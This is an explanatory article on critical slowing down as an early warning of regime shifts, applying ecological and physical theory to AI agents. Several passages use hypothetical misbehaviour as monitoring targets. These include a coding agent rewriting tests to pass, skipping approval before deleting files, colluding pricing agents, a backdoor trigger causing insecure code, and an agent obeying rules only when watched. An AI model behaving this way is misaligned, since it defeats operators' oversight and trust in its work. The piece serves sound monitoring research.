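# Critical slowing down as an early warning of behaviour change in AI agents

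## What critical slowing down is, and what it would mean for an AI agent

Critical slowing down occurs when some systems near a sudden shift and take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Physicists know it from materials close to a phase transition, such as a magnet warming towards the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. Ecologists have looked for it in lakes, fisheries and grasslands because it alters the normal fluctuations in their measurements, and can do so while the system still looks healthy.

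An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps. It chooses actions, such as running code or sending a message, and takes in the results. Agents also have patterns of behaviour that can last a long time and then change. If an agent recovers from small disturbances more slowly before such a change, a record of its actions, outputs or internal activity might provide a warning.

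### A lake, and a ball in a valley

Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, a doctoral thesis on these warnings, calls shallow lakes perhaps the best-documented case of a system with two stable states. In one state, the water is clear and plants cover the bottom. The plants keep the water clear by holding the sediment in place and affecting how nutrients cycle, and the clear water helps them grow. In the other state, the water is murky. Without plants, loose sediment gets stirred up and makes it harder for new plants to establish themselves, while algae bloom on the available nutrients. Each state sustains itself through positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause.

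Each of the two states is a regime, a pattern of behaviour that a system maintains and returns to after small disturbances. A storm may cloud a clear lake for some days, but the water then clears. A slowly changing condition that can end a regime, here the amount of nutrients washing in, is called a driver, or a control parameter in mathematics. The nutrient load can rise for years while the lake looks much as before. Then it passes a level at which the plants can no longer maintain the conditions they need, and the lake turns murky. This is a regime shift, a lasting change from one regime to another that is abrupt compared with the time spent in either. Reducing the load to just under that level does not clear the water, because the feedbacks of the murky state have taken over. The load has to fall to a second, lower threshold first, a lag known as hysteresis. Both thresholds are bifurcations,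 values of the driver at which a stable state appears, disappears or loses its stability.

The usual picture is a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's position represents the state of the lake, and the bottom of each valley represents a regime. The whole valley is the regime's basin, the set of states from which the system settles into that regime. Thick syrup covers the landscape, so the ball has no momentum and its speed depends only on the slope beneath it. A push moves the ball a little way up the side, and it rolls back.

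As the nutrient load rises, the valley of the clear lake flattens, and the hilltop that separates it from the murky valley moves closer. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) describes the valley as becoming "broader and shallower". A weaker push can now send the ball over the hill. If a push is too weak to do that, the ball still takes longer to return because the slopes are gentler. At the bifurcation, the valley bottom and the hilltop merge, and the ball rolls into the murky valley. The recovery rate, written λ (lambda), is the speed at which a small disturbance dies away, and its inverse is the recovery time. Critical slowing down is the fall of the recovery rate towards zero as a bifurcation nears.

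The recovery rate is a useful warning sign because it can change a good deal while the average condition of the lake hardly changes. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reported that in a variety of models the slowing typically begins far from the bifurcation. One could measure it by giving the system a push too small to be dangerous and timing its return. Often a deliberate push is unnecessary, because weather and chance disturb almost every real system all the time, and the slowing shows in how the system responds.

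Far from the bifurcation, the effect of each small shock fades quickly, and the record stays close to its average. Nearer the bifurcation, the effects of old shocks last until new ones arrive, so they accumulate. The record moves further from its average, which raises its variance. It also returns more slowly, so each value more closely resembles the one before it. This raises the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the next. Scheffer's group illustrated both effects with a model of a harvested population under random disturbance. The population's standard deviation was 0.016 under light harvesting and 0.091 under heavy harvesting, near the point of collapse. The correlation between successive values was 0.76 under light harvesting and 0.90 under heavy harvesting. A statistic tracked over time as a sign of slowing is called an indicator, and a short calculation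 relates both of these indicators to the recovery rate.

The indicators do not show when a system will tip. In theory, autocorrelation rises to one at the kind of bifurcation that ends the lake's clear state, but measurement error lowers the observed value, and a random shock will often tip a system well before then. Scheffer and colleagues therefore advised interpreting the signals as relative changes within one system over time.

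### From phase transitions to ecology

In physics, the idea belongs to the theory of phase transitions. Halperin (2019), in *Theory of dynamic critical phenomena*, dates the major advances in that theory to the 1960s and early 1970s, when physicists worked out how the properties of magnets and fluids behave close to a critical point and then extended the work to fluctuations over time. They found that very different materials fall into a small number of classes. Materials in the same class share a few general features, such as symmetry and the number of dimensions, and behave alike near the critical point. *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns* (2014) uses "critical slowing down" to mean that the frequencies of a material's natural motions drop to zero at the transition.

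Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the mathematics of sudden shifts from Henri Poincaré's theory of bifurcations to René Thom's catastrophe theory. In the 1960s and 1970s, Thom described how a minute change in a control parameter can make a system jump. Catastrophe theory was severely criticised and fell out of use, but by then ecologists had their own reasons to think about sudden shifts. The idea that an ecosystem might change suddenly and without warning dates from the same decades, according to Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) in *Early warning signals*. They note that the early models were limited because predicting a shift required the right model of the system, which researchers could get only after seeing the shift happen.

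In *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen?* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted?"), the ecologist Christian Wissel (1981) imagined a power station that discharges its cooling water into a river. As the river warms, some species may dwindle gradually and then vanish at a critical temperature. To find that temperature without reaching it, Wissel suggested measuring the return time after small disturbances at several safe values of the driver, here the temperature. In the simplest version of the model, the square of the inverse return time falls along a straight line as the driver approaches the threshold, so extending the line to zero shows where the threshold lies. Wissel proposed trying this on laboratory populations of rotifers, microscopic water animals, by removing a fixed number each day and raising that number step by step.

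Wissel's method needs measurements at known values of the driver, but the later indicators need only a long enough record of a system's natural fluctuations. In 2006 Stephen Carpenter and William Brock showed that variance rises before a shift in a lake model. Two years later Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate. In 2009 Scheffer's group, which included Carpenter, Brock and Dakos, reviewed this work for a wide scientific audience. They argued that systems near a bifurcation share general properties regardless of their details, so the same few statistics might work for fish stocks, brains and financial markets. At the time, the strongest experimental proof came from lasers and from nerve cells under controlled conditions. Most of the other evidence came from simple models, and the group left open how reliable the signals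 would be in large, noisy systems.

### What would count as a lake

An AI agent is also a large, noisy system. The counterpart of the water samples is a trace, which is a time series recorded from the agent. It can consist of the agent's actions, its sensor readings, the text it produces, or the activations inside its neural network, which are the numbers its artificial neurons pass on as it computes. The counterpart of the clear lake is a regime in deployed behaviour, meaning what the agent does once people are using it for real work. For example, an agent is in a regime if it asks for approval before it deletes files and goes back to asking after an occasional mistake, such as a single unapproved deletion. If the agent stops asking and does not resume, its behaviour has shifted. The onset of the shift is the first moment the new behaviour is present.

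An AI agent's counterpart to the ball is less obvious. An agent can recover from a disturbance only if something carries the disturbance's effect from one moment to the next, and what carries it varies between agents.

Many agents run on a model whose weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed while the agent works. The context, which is the text the model reads before each step, does change, as do any notes the agent keeps in a memory file. Suppose a coding agent on a long repair job spends its first few hundred steps editing the program and then running the tests. Its transcript fills up with failed attempts, and at some point it starts rewriting the tests so that they pass. The driver would be the growing number of failures in the context. A disturbance might be a single misleading error message, and the recovery time would be the number of steps before the agent returns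 to its usual editing and testing. An operator who clears the context and the memory removes both the disturbance and the driver.

Other agents have weights that keep updating. For example, a shop might retrain its customer-service agent every night on the day's customer ratings. The agent grants refunds in about a tenth of disputes. A day of unusual ratings moves that share up or down, and the following nights of training bring it back. If more and more customers give good ratings only when they get their money, the pull back towards a tenth weakens, so the share takes longer to recover. Once people hear that the agent is generous, more of them ask for refunds, and it may end up paying nearly everyone. In such an agent, recovery across nights of training could slow while recovery within a conversation stays as fast as before.

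In a group of interacting agents, the regime can belong to the whole group. Suppose ten shops on an online marketplace each let an agent set their prices. For months the agents undercut one another and prices stay near cost. When one shop charges too much by mistake, its rivals keep their prices down and the average soon returns to its earlier level. If the agents notice and respond to each other's price changes faster and faster, they may at some point all start keeping prices high. The driver is the speed of response, and the relevant trace is the average price in the market, since there might be very little to see in any one agent's log.

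Groups may be the most likely of the three to change abruptly. *Anticipating Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on networks whose members can each flip between two states and tend to follow their neighbours. If the members differ and have few connections, they flip one at a time and the network changes gradually, but if they are alike and closely connected, they keep each other from flipping until a threshold and then flip together. Copies of a single language model that read each other's messages are about as alike and as connected as members of a network can be. The review also gives an example of why quick recovery can be falsely reassuring. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from repeated storms and were considered resilient until the 1980s, when a disease killed the sea urchins that grazed on their algae and the corals collapsed.

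### Three questions for any warning

A system can slow down before a change if its stable regime is gradually becoming less stable. If a developer installs a new model overnight, or a user tells the agent to work in another way, behaviour changes at once and there is no earlier slowing to detect. Slowing can also have causes unrelated to a coming shift, which is why the 2012 review treats it as a broad sign of possible change that calls for further diagnosis. According to Clarke and colleagues, the condition driving the change must also move slowly compared with the system's own response, so that the system stays close to balance and there is enough data to measure. An agent that needs fifty steps to recover, on a job whose circumstances change every ten, does not meet this requirement.

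The available data may not show the slowing. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation may take a long series of measurements, and many agents finish their work in a few dozen steps. A log that keeps only final answers leaves out the recovery. The disturbances may also grow or shrink over time, as when users start sending harder requests, and this can hide the signal or produce a false one.

To be worth using, critical slowing down should predict the change better than simpler signs. The operator of the coding agent could already count failed attempts or check the length of the transcript. Compared with these signs, slowing should give a longer lead time between the first alarm and the onset of the change, or raise fewer false alarms. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that slowing gave no usable warning that a honeybee colony was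 about to collapse, even with close monitoring. Researchers have run few direct tests of any kind on slowing in AI agents.

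## Why slower recovery raises variance and autocorrelation

Variance and lag-one autocorrelation both depend on the recovery rate λ. Their formulas show how much each rises for a given fall in λ, and how close to a bifurcation a system must be before the rise is large.

### The derivation

Let x be the measured state of a system, such as the clarity of a lake or the share of disputes in which an agent grants a refund. Suppose that x changes over time according to

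dx/dt = f(x) + σξ(t)

Here f(x) is the rate at which the system's state x would change without noise. ξ(t) is white noise, meaning random pushes that average zero and are independent of one another, and σ is their strength. At a stable state x\*, f is zero, and it is negative just above x\* and positive just below, so the system moves back towards x\* from either side.

Close to x\*, the curve of f is almost a straight line, and a straight line can stand in for it. This step is called linearisation. Write y for the deviation x − x\*, and λ for the steepness with which f slopes downwards at x\*. Then

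dy/dt = −λy + σξ(t)

Mathematicians call this an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. If the noise stopped, a deviation would decay as e^(−λt), so 37% of it would remain after the recovery time, 1/λ. In the ball-and-valley picture, λ is the curvature of the valley floor.

The variance V comes from balancing a loss against a gain. Over a short interval Δt, recovery shrinks every deviation by a fraction λΔt. Variance is an average of squared deviations, so it shrinks by about twice that fraction. Over the same interval the noise adds σ²Δt. The variance settles where 2λVΔt = σ²Δt, which gives

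V = σ²/(2λ)

For the autocorrelation, take two measurements separated by Δt. A fraction e^(−λΔt) of the earlier deviation is still present in the later one. The rest of the later deviation comes from noise that arrived in between and has nothing to do with the earlier value. Since the variance is the same at both times, the correlation between the two measurements equals the fraction that remains:

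autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, derive both results by adding up the remaining effects of all past pushes. They give λ the opposite sign, so it rises towards zero from below as recovery slows.

Suppose that λ falls from 1 to 0.1 and that Δt is 1. The variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The strength of the noise affects only the variance, and the spacing of the measurements affects only the autocorrelation. With Δt = 0.01, the same fall in λ raises the autocorrelation only from 0.990 to 0.999, which would be very hard to see in a real record.

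### The same result in steps

An agent acts in steps, so a version in discrete time often suits it better. If a fraction φ of each deviation survives to the next step, and each step adds fresh noise with variance s², then

y(t+1) = φy(t) + noise

This is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Its lag-one autocorrelation is φ. Its variance is the sum of what remains from every past shock. The latest shock contributes s², the one before it φ²s², the one before that φ⁴s², and so on, which adds up to

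V = s²/(1 − φ²)

Earlier shocks raise the total variance to about 1.16 times s², the variance of a single shock, when φ is 0.37, and to more than five times s² when φ is 0.90.

Measuring a continuous system at regular intervals gives an AR(1) process with φ = e^(−λΔt). If φ rises from 0.37 to 0.90 while s² stays fixed, the variance rises a little less than fivefold. In the continuous system, the variance rises tenfold because slower recovery also removes less of the noise that arrives between measurements, which roughly doubles s². The smaller figure applies to an agent that works in discrete steps.

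### How the recovery rate reaches zero

How soon a warning appears depends on how λ falls as the driver approaches the bifurcation. The kind of bifurcation that ends the lake's clear state is a saddle-node, also called a fold, in which a stable and an unstable state meet and disappear. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, notes that it is the only kind to expect in a system with one state variable and one driver, unless the system has some special structure. Close to the bifurcation, a suitable choice of units reduces any such system to

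dx/dt = p − x²

where p is the distance that the driver still has to cover. The right-hand side is zero at x = √p, the valley bottom, and at x = −√p, the hilltop. The slope at the valley bottom is −2√p, so λ = 2√p and the variance is σ²/(4√p). Squaring λ gives 4p, which is the straight line that Wissel proposed extending to zero to find a river's critical temperature.

In a transcritical bifurcation, two states meet and exchange stability. This needs special structure, such as a state that exists at every value of the driver. A population of zero is such a state, because without animals there are no births. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) uses a model like those used for fish stocks, in which the harvest is proportional to the population. If the population's growth rate is 1 and the harvesting rate is u, the population shrinks smoothly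 as u rises and reaches zero at u = 1. The recovery rate is 1 − u, so it falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the bifurcation, and the variance is σ²/(2(1 − u)).

The table shows how much the variance has grown when the driver has covered a given share of the distance from its starting point.

| Share of the distance covered | Variance near a saddle-node | Variance near a transcritical bifurcation |
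|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 100 times |

The abrupt kind of shift, a saddle-node bifurcation, therefore gives the weaker warning for most of the approach. By the time variance has risen tenfold, only a hundredth of the original distance to the bifurcation remains.

The autocorrelation cannot exceed one, so it flattens out as λ approaches zero. When λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 at a spacing of 1, the autocorrelation rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, while the variance grows tenfold. For this reason, Masuda's method for forecasting where a bifurcation will occur fits the growth of the variance. Masuda tested it only on simulated data and notes that there is little experimental evidence of variance growing in this way near real tipping points.

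The recovery rate describes only the valley that the system is in. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, point out that in the standard physics of matter at equilibrium, abrupt transitions such as freezing have no precursors. The transition point is where another valley becomes deeper than the one the material occupies, and this does not change the floor of the occupied valley. A material can stay in the shallower valley for a very long time, as diamond does although graphite is the more stable form of carbon. Slowing appears only if the occupied valley is about to vanish. An agent could therefore be one large disturbance away from a much more stable pattern of behaviour without any change in its recovery rate.

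### An example with a softmax rule

*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) models two people who can each try to repair a misunderstanding or withdraw. The model uses a softmax rule, which assigns higher probabilities to options with higher payoffs. This rule is algebraically the same as the one in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a way of training AI agents that rewards them for keeping their choices varied.

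The model transfers easily to two coding agents that share a program. Suppose their edits sometimes conflict, and each agent can stop to settle the conflict or carry on regardless. Stopping pays off only if the other agent stops too. Let q be the probability that an agent stops. The next value of q is

q′ = logistic(β(αq − κ)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here α is the benefit when both agents stop, κ is what an agent loses by stopping, and β sets how closely the choice follows the payoffs. The driver is κ, which might rise as a deadline approaches.

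A steady state is a value of q that the rule maps to itself. The slope of the rule there is βαq(1 − q), which is the φ of the AR(1) process. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the slope can reach 1 only if βα is at least 4. When βα is below 4, q changes smoothly with κ and never jumps.

With α = 2 and β = 3, the slope is 6q(1 − q). When κ is between 0.862 and 1.138, there are two stable states, an upper one in which the agents nearly always settle conflicts and a lower one in which they rarely do. The upper state disappears at κ = 1.138, where q is 0.79 and the slope reaches one. After this collapse, κ has to fall below 0.862 before the agents start settling conflicts again.

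The next table shows the variance and recovery time of the upper state as κ rises. The variance is in units of s², the variance of the noise added at each step. The recovery time is the number of steps a deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its initial size.

| κ | q | Autocorrelation | Variance | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
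| 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 1.137 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 14 |

Most of the rise in variance comes very late. When the driver κ reaches 1.1, it has covered 84% of the way from 0.9 to the threshold, but the variance has grown by only about 60%. The variance nearly doubles as κ increases by another 0.03, then more than doubles again over the next 0.007. Autocorrelation gives an earlier warning, rising from 0.27 to 0.65 by κ = 1.1.

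Noise may also push the agents out of the upper state before the late part of the rise. Suppose the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 0.02. At κ = 0.9, the unstable state that separates the two regimes is about 30 standard deviations of q away from the upper state. At κ = 1.1 it is about 8 away, at 1.13 fewer than 3, and at 1.137 less than one. A pair of agents with this much noise would probably collapse before anyone could record the last row of the table.

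The level of q, the share of conflicts that an agent ignores, also rises, from about 5% at κ = 0.9 to about 17% at κ = 1.13. An operator could detect this by counting ignored conflicts, which would more than triple, and that is at least as clear a sign as the threefold rise in variance. The level changes along with the recovery rate because, in a saddle-node, the stable state √p and the recovery rate 2√p shrink together. Slowing is most useful when the level is hard to interpret or when other factors also change it.

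Nobody could determine the threshold of 1.138 from a real log. Litchiowong, who also looked for the indicators in real online conversations, says that α and β cannot be estimated directly from such records. But the direction of the changes and how late they appear do carry over to real systems.

### What the derivation assumes

The formulas hold if the driver changes slowly, the noise is small and constant in strength, the system stays near its stable state, and the measured variable reflects the direction in which recovery is slowing. Some changes of behaviour violate these conditions completely, but the conditions can also be only partly met.

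Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, express the speed condition as an ordering of three timescales. The noise must vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the driver reaches the bifurcation. The second requirement becomes harder to meet near the bifurcation, because the recovery time grows while the remaining distance shrinks. For a saddle-node, Kuehn gives the size of the zone where the approximation fails. If the driver is a thousand times slower than the system, the zone begins roughly 0.01 from the bifurcation, in the units of the equation above.

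Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime*, compared the formulas with the full spread of possible states, calculated numerically, to measure the errors. When the driver moved fast, the variance stayed below σ²/(2λ) because the fluctuations had no time to grow to their new size. With larger noise, the variance was higher than the formula gives. The side of the valley that faces the hilltop is gentler than in the straight-line approximation, so large fluctuations take longer to return.

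Large noise also tips systems before they reach the bifurcation. In one of Ritchie and Sieber's calculations, the typical fluctuation was initially about a sixth as large as the distance to the hilltop. By the time the driver stopped, three quarters of the way to the bifurcation, the system had about an 80% chance of having already tipped. Variance and autocorrelation both rose beforehand, but an operator who waited for the steep final part of the curve would usually have been too late.

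A rise in variance indicates slower recovery only if the strength of the noise stays constant, because the variance is also proportional to σ². If the variance of the disturbances doubles, perhaps because an agent's users start sending more varied requests, the variance of the record doubles with no change in recovery. The autocorrelation does not change, which is one reason to compute both. Noise that is correlated over time can also raise the autocorrelation. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) shows that with some kinds of noise in which extreme shocks are common, the variance in the linearised equation is infinite.

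A system is near its stable state only once it has finished settling. An agent in the first steps of a task may still be reading files and forming a plan. Measurements from that period drift in one direction, which raises both variance and autocorrelation even though the agent is not losing stability.

The condition on the measured variable is probably the hardest to check in an AI agent, because the agent's state has many dimensions. Near a bifurcation, recovery usually slows in only one direction, while the others stay stable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen studied a measurement that mixes the slowing direction with an unrelated, stable one. Its variance still grows without limit at the bifurcation, but the stable part can hide the growth until very late. If the stable part contributes nine tenths of the initial variance and an alarm sounds when the total has risen by half, the variance of the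 slowing part must reach six times its initial value to trigger the alarm. Before a saddle-node bifurcation, this happens after the driver has covered 97% of the distance, compared with 56% when only the slowing direction is measured.

Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals*, proves a general version of this result for systems with many variables. A single measured variable is guaranteed to show rising variance and an autocorrelation approaching one if recovery along one direction becomes much slower than along the others, the variable picks up movement in that direction, and noise pushes the system along it. If either of the last two conditions fails, the measurements can look normal even when recovery has slowed completely. For example, an agent's habit of asking for approval might be weakening, but if nothing has recently tempted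 it to skip asking, there will be no small lapses after which to measure its recovery.

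## Which changes of behaviour slow down first and which do not

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes three ways a system can leave a regime. The driver can carry it through a bifurcation, noise can push it out of its basin, or the driver can change so fast that the system falls behind the stable state it was tracking. The paper's simple model of the global climate can tip in all three ways, and a real system may combine them. Behaviour can also change smoothly, without crossing a threshold, or because someone alters the system from outside.

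### Bifurcations and chance jumps

A system slows down as derived above when its driver moves slowly towards a saddle-node bifurcation, but some other bifurcations happen without this slowing. Boettiger and colleagues collected examples from ecology, several of them involving chaotic systems, which fluctuate irregularly within fixed bounds and never settle at a steady level. In a model of three species spread over six patches of habitat, a small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, with no earlier change in the variance of the populations. In a model of fast-growing prey, heavier predation lowered the variance and raised the autocorrelation until the prey died out.

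Shifts that spread through space can also occur without slowing beforehand. A dry landscape might consist of many plots, each of which can switch between two kinds of vegetation under the influence of its neighbours. Beyond a certain level of rainfall, the Maxwell point, a patch that has switched spreads outwards and can take over the whole landscape. Most plots may be far from their own bifurcations when this happens, so the landscape as a whole shows no slowing. A group of agents that copy one another could change in the same way, with the change starting in a single pair.

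Noise can push a system over the hilltop while the driver stays constant, in which case the valley keeps its shape and the recovery rate does not change. Simulated systems that are about to jump still show a pattern that looks like a warning, because they have to climb the side of the valley on their way out. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) found the same pattern before large excursions of every kind, even in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which has only one stable state. The climb is also fast, so the pattern would leave little time to act.

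Many real shifts probably involve both mechanisms, since a chance jump becomes more likely as a valley flattens. In these cases, slowing indicates a rising risk of a jump, but the timing of the jump is still random.

### When the driver moves too fast

If a system's stable state moves at speed r and the system follows it with recovery rate λ, the system trails behind by a distance r/λ. If that lag is greater than the distance from the stable state to the edge of its basin, the system tips, even though the stable state never disappears. For example, an agent might have a recovery rate of 0.1 per step and a basin that extends 0.2 from the stable state. If changing circumstances move the stable state by 0.01 per step, the agent trails by 0.1 and stays in the basin. At 0.03 per step, it would trail by 0.3 and fall outside the basin.

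In this linear version λ never changes, so neither indicator gives any warning. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) reports that Ashwin's group saw no reason to expect one, since this kind of tipping involves no loss of stability. But real valleys are curved, and a system that lags behind sits partway up the side. Ashwin and colleagues worked through a saddle-node valley that keeps its shape while it moves. In the notation of the previous section, the deviation y from the moving valley follows

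dy/dt = p − r − y²

Increasing the speed r has the same effect as moving the driver closer to the bifurcation. The system recovers at the rate 2√(p − r) until r exceeds p, when it tips. The variance therefore grows with r, as it does when the driver approaches a saddle-node.

Slowing can therefore precede this kind of tipping if the speed builds up gradually. If the speed changes quickly, the fluctuations lag behind. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) studied the same model with noise and a varying speed. Variance and autocorrelation rose only some time after the valley had moved fastest. The most likely escape was also delayed, so the signal still had some use.

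*Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) compared simulated collapses of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Both indicators rose clearly before a rate-induced collapse, which is caused by a fast-changing driver, but only variance rose clearly before a collapse caused by a bifurcation. This is weak evidence because it comes from individual runs and the timing of the rate-induced collapse was partly a guess.

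A fast-changing driver can also make a system tip late, because the system has not yet responded when the driver passes the bifurcation (*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, 2025). *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) found that the driver's level and speed interact, and that there can be more than one critical speed. For an agent, it would be sensible to record both how far the suspected driver has changed and how fast it is changing.

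### Smooth changes and narrowing valleys

Slowing can also occur without a bifurcation, as Kéfi and colleagues showed in 2013. In one of their models, which Boettiger and colleagues describe, grazing reduces a prey population smoothly. As grazing increases, the valley flattens and then steepens again. Variance and autocorrelation rise to a rounded peak and then fall, but the population never jumps.

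The two coding agents from the previous section show how misleading this is. When β, the sensitivity to payoffs, was 3, their willingness to stop and settle conflicts collapsed when κ, the cost of stopping, reached 1.138. If β is 1.8, βα is below 4 and no collapse is possible. The next table shows what happens as κ rises.

| κ | Probability of stopping, q | Autocorrelation | Variance, in units of s² |
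|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 3.9 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.1 |

The peak readings are higher than the 0.83 and 3.2 measured in the abrupt version at κ = 1.13, just before its collapse. Nobody could distinguish the two cases using the indicators alone. The difference matters to an operator because the smooth change is reversible, so q goes back up along the same path if κ falls again.

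Some bifurcations are gradual and harmless at first. For example, a steady state can start to oscillate with swings that grow from zero. The indicators rise before these changes too, so an alarm based on slowing will also sound for some changes that need no urgent response.

A system can also look more stable while becoming more likely to switch. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) considers a valley that narrows while its depth stays the same. If the valley shrinks to half its width, its curvature quadruples, so the system recovers four times as fast and its variance falls to a quarter. But it also escapes four times sooner on average, because the hilltop is as many standard deviations away as before and the faster system has four times as many chances to cross it in the same time.

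Titus and colleagues simulated 5,000 populations losing territory to a competitor. Each died out if it fell below a minimum size, which shrank along with the territory. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, but no population survived past time 871. A fall in these indicators is not a reliable alarm either, because they also fall when a valley narrows and deepens, which makes the system safer. If a valley narrows and flattens at the same time, the two effects can cancel out and leave the indicators unchanged.

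Something similar could happen to an agent whose context fills up with near-identical examples of how to answer. Its answers would vary less and return to the pattern faster after a departure, but a smaller departure might be enough to start a different pattern. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat unusually steady behaviour as proof of safety.

### What changes an agent's behaviour

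The table matches common causes of change in agents to these kinds.

| Cause | Kind of change | Slowing beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Sudden outside change | No |
| Edited prompt | Sudden outside change | No, unless many small edits add up |
| Lost memory | Sudden outside change | No, unless notes disappear gradually |
| Trigger that switches a learned policy | Sudden outside change | No |
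| Deliberate change of strategy | A decision, with no loss of stability | Not expected |
| Slow accumulation of context | Slow driver | Possible |
| Continued learning | Slow driver | Possible |

A new model version replaces the system, so the old record describes a stable state that no longer exists. Editing the prompt or losing a memory file leaves the model the same but changes the agent's circumstances in one step. In each case, operators can learn more from a change log than from any statistic.

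A trigger is an input that makes an agent switch to behaviour it learned in training. Suppose an agent has learned to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a file. Two copies of the agent do the same work for 500 steps and produce identical traces. At step 501, only one copy opens a file with the phrase in it. Every statistic computed from the first 500 steps has the same value for both copies, so no method that uses only the past trace, however sensitive, can show which copy is about to change.

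A single input can also set off a change in an agent that was already losing stability. The coding agent that starts rewriting its tests after its fortieth failure does so partly because the previous 39 weakened its habit of editing the program. The fortieth error message acts as a disturbance, and the agent's recovery from disturbances may well have slowed before it arrived. An operator can distinguish this from a trigger by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same message early in the task. If the copy switches too, the message alone was enough. The sharp breaks that researchers have seen in instruction following could likewise come from a single input or from an earlier loss of stability.

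A deliberate change of strategy is harder to anticipate. An agent might follow its rules only while it expects someone to check its work. It would then have a reason to correct small lapses quickly right up to the switch. Slowing is therefore poorly suited to detecting deception, which is one of the changes operators most want to know about in advance.

Critical slowing down is most likely to precede behaviour changes caused by growing contexts or continued learning, because both can weaken a habit gradually. But the steps have to be small and slow compared with how quickly the agent recovers from disturbances. An agent that reads one very long document takes in a large change of context at once. A nightly retraining run that changes behaviour a great deal is closer to a new model version than to a gradual change.

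### Whether learned agents have stable states

All of this assumes that an agent has a regime it returns to. The most direct evidence on language models comes from conversations between them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. In the self-play condition, two copies of the same model debated, with one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. A separate program converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for the topic so the remainder reflected the manner of the debate more than its subject.

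The conversations started in a shared region and moved apart, and each model ended in its own area. The same thing happened when both speakers had the neutral role of discussant. When selected debates were repeated with three random seeds, they ended in similar places.

Ko and Geiping measured how distinct the areas were with a basin-separation score. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies.

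| Model | Basin-separation score |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns only) | 1.84 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 |

Ko and Geiping's threshold for separation, a score above one, is too low. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spreads of both sets. The score therefore exceeds one whenever replies vary, and two models with identical sets of final replies would score exactly two. Half of the models score below two. These models may still be separate, because a tightly clustered neighbour lowers the score, but the score does not show that they are. The repeated runs and the plotted paths are better evidence that models end up in different places.

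Ending in the same area also does not establish a basin in the sense used here, which requires a return after a disturbance. Debates between different models come closer to testing for such a return. On average, the two speakers' final replies were 23.6% closer together than in self-play. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual area, and Claude Haiku only 27%. But the partner kept talking until the end, so the debates do not show whether either model would have returned to its own usual area once the partner stopped. Other researchers have disturbed language-model loops and timed their recovery.

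Ko and Geiping also review cases in which the end state is easier to recognise. Over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols with hardly any words. The philosophical phase is probably a passing stage rather than a regime, so it can end without any bifurcation or slowing.

In another study, a model that repeatedly paraphrased its own output ended up alternating between two versions. This pattern is stable, but its lag-one autocorrelation is strongly negative because each value resembles the one two steps earlier, not the one just before it. An operator would have to compare every second step to see whether recovery was slowing.

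### Bifurcations in groups of learning agents

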